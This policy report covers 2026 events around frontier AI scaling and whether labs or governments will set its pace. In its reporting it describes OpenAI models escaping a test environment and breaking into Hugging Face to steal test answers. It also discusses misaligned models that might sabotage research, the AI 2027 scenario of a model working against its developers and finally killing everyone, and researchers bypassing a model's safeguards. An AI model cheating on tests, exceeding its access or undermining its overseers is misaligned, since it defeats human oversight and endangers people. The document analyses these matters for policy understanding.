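# Who will decide how fast frontier AI is scaled in the late 2020s: labs or governments, and which is likelier to slow down

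## What a scaling decision is and who could make it

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence that exists at a given time. Developers advance it by scaling, which means training each new model with more computing power (compute), more data and better methods. The first stage of training, pretraining, usually uses the most compute. During it, the model learns from a large amount of text and other data. Later stages shape how the model behaves and what it does well. Frontier labs are the handful of companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

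Those companies have mostly set their own pace, but during 2026 people inside and outside them began to doubt that they should. Some worried about misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers did not intend. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). There was also worry about speed, because AI had begun to do much of the labs' own research. On one Saturday in September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. It is still unclear who will decide how fast frontier AI is scaled in the years to 2030, and whether they will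 slow it down or speed it up.

### The labs and the governments

The American frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI make the most capable systems. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Progress at the frontier is also speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

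Among governments, the United States matters most because the leading labs are American. China comes next because its labs are the closest behind. The European Union regulates general-purpose models sold in its market.

The US government is several actors. The Commerce Department controls exports and runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. The Pentagon is a customer, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after he and Amodei failed to agree on military use of Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). President Trump prefers to leave the companies to themselves, and told reporters that "they have to self-police", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Congress would struggle to overrule him. The November elections gave the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the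 Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Some states have passed their own frontier AI laws, and the lawmakers behind three of them asked the labs, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), to agree on a common pace.

### Buying compute

A lab buys or rents chips, and the data centres and electricity to run them, well before it knows what the resulting model will be able to do. The chief executive and the board make this choice within limits set by investors and suppliers. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, more than any other public offering on record. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put off his company's listing until 2027, citing safety. Governments influence the supply of chips and power. The United States restricts exports of advanced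 chips to China, and the Trump administration has pressed technology companies to pay for their own power. In March, seven of them signed a voluntary pledge to do so, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

Buying chips commits a lab to earning the money back, and many other people now have a stake in whether it does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the share of the stock market that depends on AI at roughly 40%. But the lab doesn't have to use the chips for training, since they can also serve paying customers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases a policy on this in *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests that the government require labs to devote, say, 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

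### Starting a training run

No American agency has to approve a training run, so the chief executive has more freedom here than anywhere else. A pretraining run occupies a large block of compute and produces a set of weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so a lab that trains a stronger model also has to guard it.

This autumn Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to allow time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Smaller research runs continue, and the company will postpone again if it judges the work unfinished in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic alone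 decides when the work is good enough. It concedes, however, that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay therefore very probably happened, but Anthropic still decides how long it lasts.

The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so it is hard to tell how investors viewed the delay.

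Amodei wants Congress to limit the discretion of lab leaders like him by requiring a risk assessment when a lab starts training a new frontier model and letting the authorities block a run that poses unacceptable risks.

### Using a new model inside the lab

A lab can start using a new model for the lab's own research the day training ends. If that goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. For example, one model might find a way to train its successor in half the time, and the successor, being a better researcher, might find an even bigger speedup for the model after that.

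Labs have automated part of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its own codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic concedes that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52. People still chose the problems, and in June no model could design its own successor unaided. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement had started across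 the industry.

This is why a rule that applies only at release can miss so much of what happens earlier. In March Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about working with Mythos Preview, and their median guess was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI (Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower). On 7 April the public first learned what the model could do. So for weeks at least, a model that nobody outside the company could examine was helping to build the next ones. Unreleased models can also do damage. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

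A further danger is that the model doing the research may be misaligned. The AI Futures Project worries that such a model, if capable enough, could sabotage the research or train its successor to serve its own ends. A lab that immediately uses a new model for research commits itself to building on the output of a model its researchers have barely studied.

Labs currently decide for themselves how long to wait before using a new model to make later models more capable. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after training ends for models that advance the frontier, with safety and security work exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months, so that the public would probably get each model before the lab's own researchers could use it to build another.

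The US government has already intervened in a lab's internal operations once, through a law meant for something else. When it applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June, the ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a company can violate such controls merely by letting foreign staff use a restricted model through an internal tool.

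### Releasing it

Outsiders have the most say over release. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the government barred foreign nationals from both models on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had trained a new filter, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Also in June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government asked it to, according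 to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon, which played a part in this, also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The company said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that governments often seek its advice on security risks. A cloud supplier can evidently affect a release without formal power over it.

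Releasing a model commits a lab to supporting it and taking responsibility for it. It also lets rivals train their own models on its outputs. Boards are only now getting a formal role in safety. Under the voluntary White House accord of September, each signatory aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

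### Who decides, and in which direction

Knowing whether labs or governments will decide is not enough to predict the pace of scaling, because the events of 2026 do not fit the assumption that labs want speed and governments want caution.

| | Slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| **Labs decide** | Anthropic puts off pretraining its next model from November to January | Labs put each new model to work on building the next |
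| **Governments decide** | US export controls lead Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for nearly three weeks | A government takes charge of development in order to beat a rival country |

Only the bottom right cell is hypothetical. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, argues that other countries would carry on regardless. Both positions leave the labs free to go fast without ordering them to. The same actor can also be in two cells at once. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the same month it had planned to start the training run it postponed, and the June export controls held up a release without forbidding anyone to train.

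People often confuse different meanings of "slower". A pause is a temporary stop to training or using more capable models. According to Altman, OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face break-in. Pacing limits how fast capability rises while letting development continue. A compulsory 60-day wait before a new model helps to build the next would be an example. In a unilateral slowdown, a single lab or country slows down whether or not its rivals follow, as with Anthropic's delay to January. A pause can also be unilateral, since the term describes who acts rather than how much they slow down.

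The distinction between slowing, pausing and stopping AI development matters because people who support one often oppose another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but says in the same paragraph that developers need to slow down.

### Chronology of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Mythos model can find and exploit long-hidden software flaws | Axios |
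| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government review of frontier models | Crowell & Moring |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for the option of a verified global pause | Axios |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls to both models | Anthropic |
| Late June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request | Axios |
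| 30 June | The US government lifts the export controls | Anthropic |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | Axios |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 lab employees publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nolan |
| 4 September | Authors of three state AI laws ask the labs to agree a pacing framework | New York State Assembly |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives | WYSO |
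| 12 September | Amodei and Altman call for a slowdown | WYSO |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Crowell & Moring |
| 4 October | Trump announces a federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force | CBS News |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus discloses a delay to pretraining | Tech Trenches |
| Early November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Wiblin |
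| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Tech Trenches |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | WPXI |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the pretraining delay and proposes five principles for legislation | Mynavi News |
| 3 December | The accord's signatories agree to hire outside auditors by the end of the year | CNA |

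## The view that labs will keep the decision

One forecast for the late 2020s is that labs will keep making scaling decisions because nobody else will be able to. Labs know what their models can do months before any official does, they improve those models faster than legislatures pass laws, and private investors pay for the chips and the staff. The current US administration also wants the companies to regulate themselves.

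### What labs know before anyone else

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence of how little outsiders can see. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they interviewed employees and studied data on training, compute and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October.

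METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the trend had not changed. Even well-informed outsiders had guessed too low. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

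METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as in the comparison years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which is less precise than the index suggests. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years. METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, since people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by as much.

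The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speedup would give others a roadmap. That is a good reason, and it will apply again, because the evidence most likely to convince outsiders that a lab is speeding up is often what would help a competitor most.

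Labs can also leave a misleading impression without redacting anything. Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled the pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a figure above two plausible, although the company suspected its estimate was too high rather than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher about the February report, finding that it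 did not adequately support its conclusion and that its staff survey was weak evidence about risk.

A government could narrow the gap between what labs and officials know by requiring the access that Anthropic volunteered. Until one does, officials will learn about most unreleased models only when a lab chooses to tell them.

### Laws that come late and count the wrong thing

The US set up its scheme for reviewing new models quickly by government standards. Trump signed the order on 2 June, and on 3 August the administration announced that the framework was finished, without disclosing its contents (Fortune, 2026). The scheme lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before launch. But Anthropic finished training a model in July and still had not released it when METR published its findings on 5 November. Even a full 30-day review could not have begun before October, about three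 months after training finished.

Congress has been slower. The House went into recess on 17 September and was not due back until after the election, so Anthropic may have trained a new model while members were away campaigning. But the Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* suggests that legislators will rush to act after a serious incident, such as an AI-enabled attack on a bank or on critical infrastructure. A forecast that labs will keep the decision until 2030 therefore depends partly on no such incident happening first, or on Congress responding to it weakly.

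When legislators act, they have to define which models the law covers, and they have often done so by the number of operations, or arithmetic steps, used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 frontier AI law uses a threshold of 10^26. This measure is attractive because a lab can work it out before it starts a run.

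A threshold of 10^26 operations would miss much of the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute, the quantity that these laws measure, had typically been too high.

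The weakness comes from better methods, which Kaplan thinks have contributed more than compute to recent gains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose that each year's improvements cut the compute needed for some dangerous capability to a third. Training a model with that capability might take 3 × 10^26 operations in the first year, 10^26 in the second and about 3 × 10^25 in the third. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would cover the first model but not the last, although both are equally dangerous. METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a regulator who tracked only compute would have had no sign of it.

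Governments could still regulate compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. They could limit how many chips labs have or, as the AI Futures Project proposes, how much of their compute goes to research. The size of a single training run, however, is a poor way to identify dangerous models. Legislators could instead set a threshold for capability, but then somebody would have to test each model before its release. At the moment, only the lab itself or evaluators it has let in can do that, so the information gap would remain.

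### Private money and private staff

In a securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The United States spends roughly that much on defence in a year, although Anthropic will spread its spending over many years. A government that wanted to train frontier models itself would have to take over such contracts or build equivalent capacity.

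Even with the chips and the weights, a government would need researchers, who could refuse to work for it. Anthropic told METR that research still advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant. The researchers' leverage may not last, because METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI work would soon matter more. The more of the research AI can do, the fewer willing people a government would need.

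### The argument that a worried lab can simply stop

David Sacks was Trump's AI adviser until May and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. On 13 September, the day after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, Sacks told them to go ahead. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow the frontier themselves because they have a duopoly there and say their lead is widening. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote, but if the unreleased models were frightening enough, slowing down would be responsible. He said the companies should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission, a suspension of antitrust law or a new system of regulatory approval.

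Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the same argument on Fox News a week later. He said a company that believes its technology is unsafe can just stop without being forced to, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was also happy for the labs to slow down if they wanted to but opposed an emergency moratorium by Congress, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Trump, who has refused to slow the industry, called self-regulation the most appropriate approach, Huo (2026) reported in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*.

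Sacks and Kratsios are right that a lab needs no permission to slow itself down. Altman said in September that OpenAI's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). But one lab can slow down without the frontier slowing, and Sacks does not seem to expect the frontier to slow. He said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that companies unable to make their products safe should "step aside for people who can do that", and that China would race ahead if American development paused. A lab that fears the technology itself, rather than its own handling of it, achieves much less by stopping if someone else will continue.

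If officials cannot see the evidence that labs see, as Sacks' remark suggests, they also cannot tell whether a lab that kept going should have stopped. Self-policing then depends on the judgement of the people who have the most to gain from continuing.

Kratsios answers that the government already has tools for such cases. In the same interview, he gave the example of the June letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to SBS's *백악관 "미국 정부, AI 문제 발생했을 때 대처할 수단 있다"*. That episode is evidence against any strong version of the view that labs decide alone. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had already described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. However, the June evidence concerned a model already on sale, which researchers at Amazon could test themselves. Officials would find it much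 harder to get such evidence about a model still inside a lab.

### Whether a lab can afford to slow down

Anthropic's November filing gives some idea of what stopping might cost. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. It made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a slowdown. At the third quarter's rate of sales, the $895 billion of commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic is counting on much higher sales, which will be hard to achieve if its models fall behind.

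A lab can probably afford a short delay, since its chips can serve customers in the meantime. A company that has been paying high prices for extra computing may even save money by postponing a large run. But if a lab stopped for a year while its rivals continued, its customers could move to better models, and it would still have computing bills to pay. The filing is therefore consistent with Anthropic's delay to January, but it doesn't show whether the company could afford a much longer one.

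OpenAI has no public shareholders yet, but it needs outside funding to pay for compute. Each new capability helps a lab justify its next funding round or data centre, or its stock listing, according to Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, which cites Reuters on whether any competitor can risk slowing down first. Barack Obama said in September that the companies have to justify their valuations, so their commercial needs conflict with society's, according to El Financiero's *Trump anuncia una ‘Fuerza IA’ y un ‘zar’ para supervisar su avance* (2026). CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* reports that Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman, thinks the labs are asking for regulation because none wants to accept limits that its competitors escape.

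Sacks thinks that commercial pressure favours caution. A lab whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous product-liability claims, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. This gives labs good reason to make their products more reliable, but less reason to delay a model that they use only for research, which has no customers. Lawsuits also couldn't recover the full cost of a catastrophe if it exceeded the company's assets.

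Going public can also lead a lab to disclose information that bears on public safety, because that information matters to investors too. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a judgment based on what it expected from future models.

### What boards and charters can do

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A board that delayed a model for safety reasons would have a good defence if investors sued. But the directors have no duty to slow down, and only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue them for neglecting the public purpose. Anthropic added a safeguard in 2023 by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and gained the right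 to elect a majority of its board over time.

Voting control can also protect an executive from investors, but it does not make them cautious. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and could slow its AI work even if other shareholders objected. Yet Meta did not support a coordinated slowdown, according to Huo.

A board also needs the support of its staff. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and within a week Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving the board. A board that tried to slow a lab today might get more support, since more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed the July letter in favour of pacing.

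## The view that governments will take control of frontier development

Some forecasters think that the labs' advantages in knowledge and money will stop mattering once a government decides that frontier AI is vital to national security. They disagree about what the government would do next. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a single government-led project. The AI Futures Project imagined officials joining the management of the leading company. Convergence Analysis, a research group, expects labs to stay in private hands while officials steer them through contracts, security rules and other forms of soft control.

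### One government project

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* (chapter IV, "The Project"), the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He expected officials in Washington to grow more alarmed in 2026 or 2027, after AI hacked critical systems or helped novices make bioweapons, or after Chinese spies were discovered in the labs. The labs would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

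Aschenbrenner thinks the government could take control without owning anything, and he compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He argues that private companies cannot protect superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, from Chinese espionage, and that officials will not let a chief executive command what amounts to the country's most powerful weapon. He calls a government project "inevitable" and says the open questions are when it will happen and how competently it will be run.

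The government's apparent inactivity does not trouble Aschenbrenner. He notes that Einstein warned Roosevelt about atomic weapons in a 1939 letter, but the full-scale effort to build one did not begin until December 1941. In February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, yet the country shut down within weeks. These cases show that governments can move suddenly, but Aschenbrenner chose emergencies in which they eventually did.

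A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* splits the forecast into two claims: that military and intelligence agencies will get involved, and that their involvement will look like nationalisation. Only the first has come true so far. Some of the alarming demonstrations it predicted happened on time, since Anthropic's Mythos found long-hidden software flaws and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But the labs have not merged, Trump wants them to police themselves, and the Pentagon has expelled one of the leading labs from its supply chain. The forecast has until the end of 2028 to come true. Aschenbrenner now runs a $1.5 billion hedge fund focused on AI, according to Fortune (2025), so he has a financial stake in how the technology develops.

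### A committee of officials and executives

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional leading lab called OpenBrain. Governments take control gradually in the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, told Lawfare in August that it was a best guess about the future, unlike the later *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a recommendation.

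| Date in the scenario | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise AI research and gather its best researchers around one company |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain |
| February 2027 | China steals a model; the US president has just rejected nationalisation, but now puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team |
| May 2027 | OpenBrain's contract requires security clearances for everyone working on its models |
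| August 2027 | The White House plans how it could take rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain |
| October 2027 | After a leak about a misaligned model, officials join company leaders on an Oversight Committee |

The committee must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that some researchers suspect of working against them. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers gather enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down and build a less capable model whose reasoning they can read. In the other, the race ending, OpenBrain continues at nearly full speed, the government spreads its AI through the military, and the AI eventually kills everyone. Government involvement precedes both endings, so it does not determine which one happens. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them.

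Even in the slowdown ending, the government uses its strongest power to protect its lead. In November 2027 the president shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

Only the first two steps were due by December 2026. The Pentagon expanded its AI contracts, but with eight companies rather than one. China has not merged its labs. The authors had warned that their forecasts became much less certain after 2026. Although 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, their median dates were later.

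AI 2027 did better on technology and was, if anything, too cautious about sales. In the scenario, AI triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research in January 2027. Better algorithms account for only about half of the scenario's AI progress, so overall progress would at most roughly double. METR estimated that Anthropic had reached about that pace by this autumn. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in all of 2026, while Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone.

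The scenario also assumed that OpenBrain would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026 several companies were competing for the lead, as *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* points out. This makes a takeover harder, because officials would have to choose one company and the others would have more reason to resist. *AI 2027* concedes in a note that taking data centres from unwilling chief executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

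### Soft nationalisation

Convergence Analysis published *Soft Nationalization* in August 2024, partly as a reply to Aschenbrenner. It predicts that the US government will tighten its control of the labs step by step as security worries grow, and will take full ownership only as a last resort. The paper lists thirteen sets of measures, each ranging from mild to severe. Oversight, for example, ranges from monitoring a lab's data to stationing officials inside it, and limits on development range from requiring labs to report large training runs to banning such runs.

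Its argument against full nationalisation is mainly practical. Private investors had already put more than $1 trillion into the industry. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built their AI teams into the rest of their business. American policymakers also tend to believe that competition produces innovation, so they would worry that a takeover would make the country lose its lead.

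The paper illustrates the idea with three invented cases. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away top researchers, and the US restricts where such people can work and travel. In late 2029, a Chinese advance in autonomous weapons leads Washington to put representatives on the labs' boards. The government buys a company outright only in 2035, when a biotech company's AI makes it easy to design bioweapons. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors expected government involvement to grow over two to five years.

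A critic in the same discussion replied that a government really afraid of superintelligence would consider the obstacles small. That seems right, so the forecast depends on how frightened officials become. Convergence Analysis itself warned against committing to any one scenario.

So far, events fit this forecast best. In 2026 the government tested models, signed contracts, blacklisted a supplier and restricted exports, but it did not buy a lab. The forecast was also the easiest to get right, because under it even ordinary contracts and reporting rules count as steps towards control. The paper's riskier prediction, that Washington would not choose to slow frontier AI without an international agreement that included China, has also held up.

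### Whom to trust

None of the three forecasts gives a probability of nationalisation, so they are hard to score precisely. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) offers some indirect evidence. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everybody had underestimated AI. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

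This is a reason to take seriously the capability forecasts of people who expected rapid progress, but it is much weaker evidence for their political forecasts. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both assumed that officials who saw powerful AI coming would want to control it. The Trump administration has seen a good deal of powerful AI and has not wanted to run the labs.

### Emergency powers and contracts

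The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities, and make them put government orders ahead of other work, if national defence requires it. It also lets officials demand information from an industry. The Biden administration used this milder power in 2023 to make the labs report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

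Nobody knows whether the act could do much more. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that it might provide a legal basis for a single government project. Presidents have mostly used it to redirect physical goods, such as medical supplies during Covid, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* A lab's data centres fit that pattern fairly well, but an order to hand over model weights would be new. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with something close to that this year, but used a supply-chain law instead. According to Claw Times, which cites The Atlantic, he suggested that the act would let him take the company's technology on whatever terms the government wanted.

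The government has used contracts more than any other route. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on a presidential memorandum about AI and national security. The memorandum tells agencies to use models from several suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to merge the labs. It also tells them to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. A lab that discovered misalignment in such a model might therefore need the government's permission to switch it off.

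### The dispute with the Department of War

The fight between Anthropic and the Defense Department is the best test so far of what contracts can achieve. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the official record behind these actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

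The government had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled against it on one and for it on the other. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise military systems. In August the California court ruled that the government had misused this law and had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out about how the government should use AI (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers risks from "any person". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under that law by two votes to one.

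The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority noted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. It also accepted the department's concern that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the decision. In the meantime, the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but the wider ban on doing business with the company is blocked.

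The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that the ruling may allow a law aimed at hostile suppliers to be used against American companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The majority also found that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot alter the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. This gives a lab that wants defence work a reason to train models that refuse less often.

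But the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not the pace of scaling, and Anthropic kept training and releasing models throughout. A blacklist works only if the company needs the contracts, and Anthropic's growth suggests it did not need these badly.

### Security rules and export controls

The government can write security rules into its contracts and classify information it owns or controls. Private research is not secret by default, except for some nuclear work. A lab that works on a classified network must follow strict rules for that work, but those rules do not give officials control over how the lab guards the weights of its commercial models.

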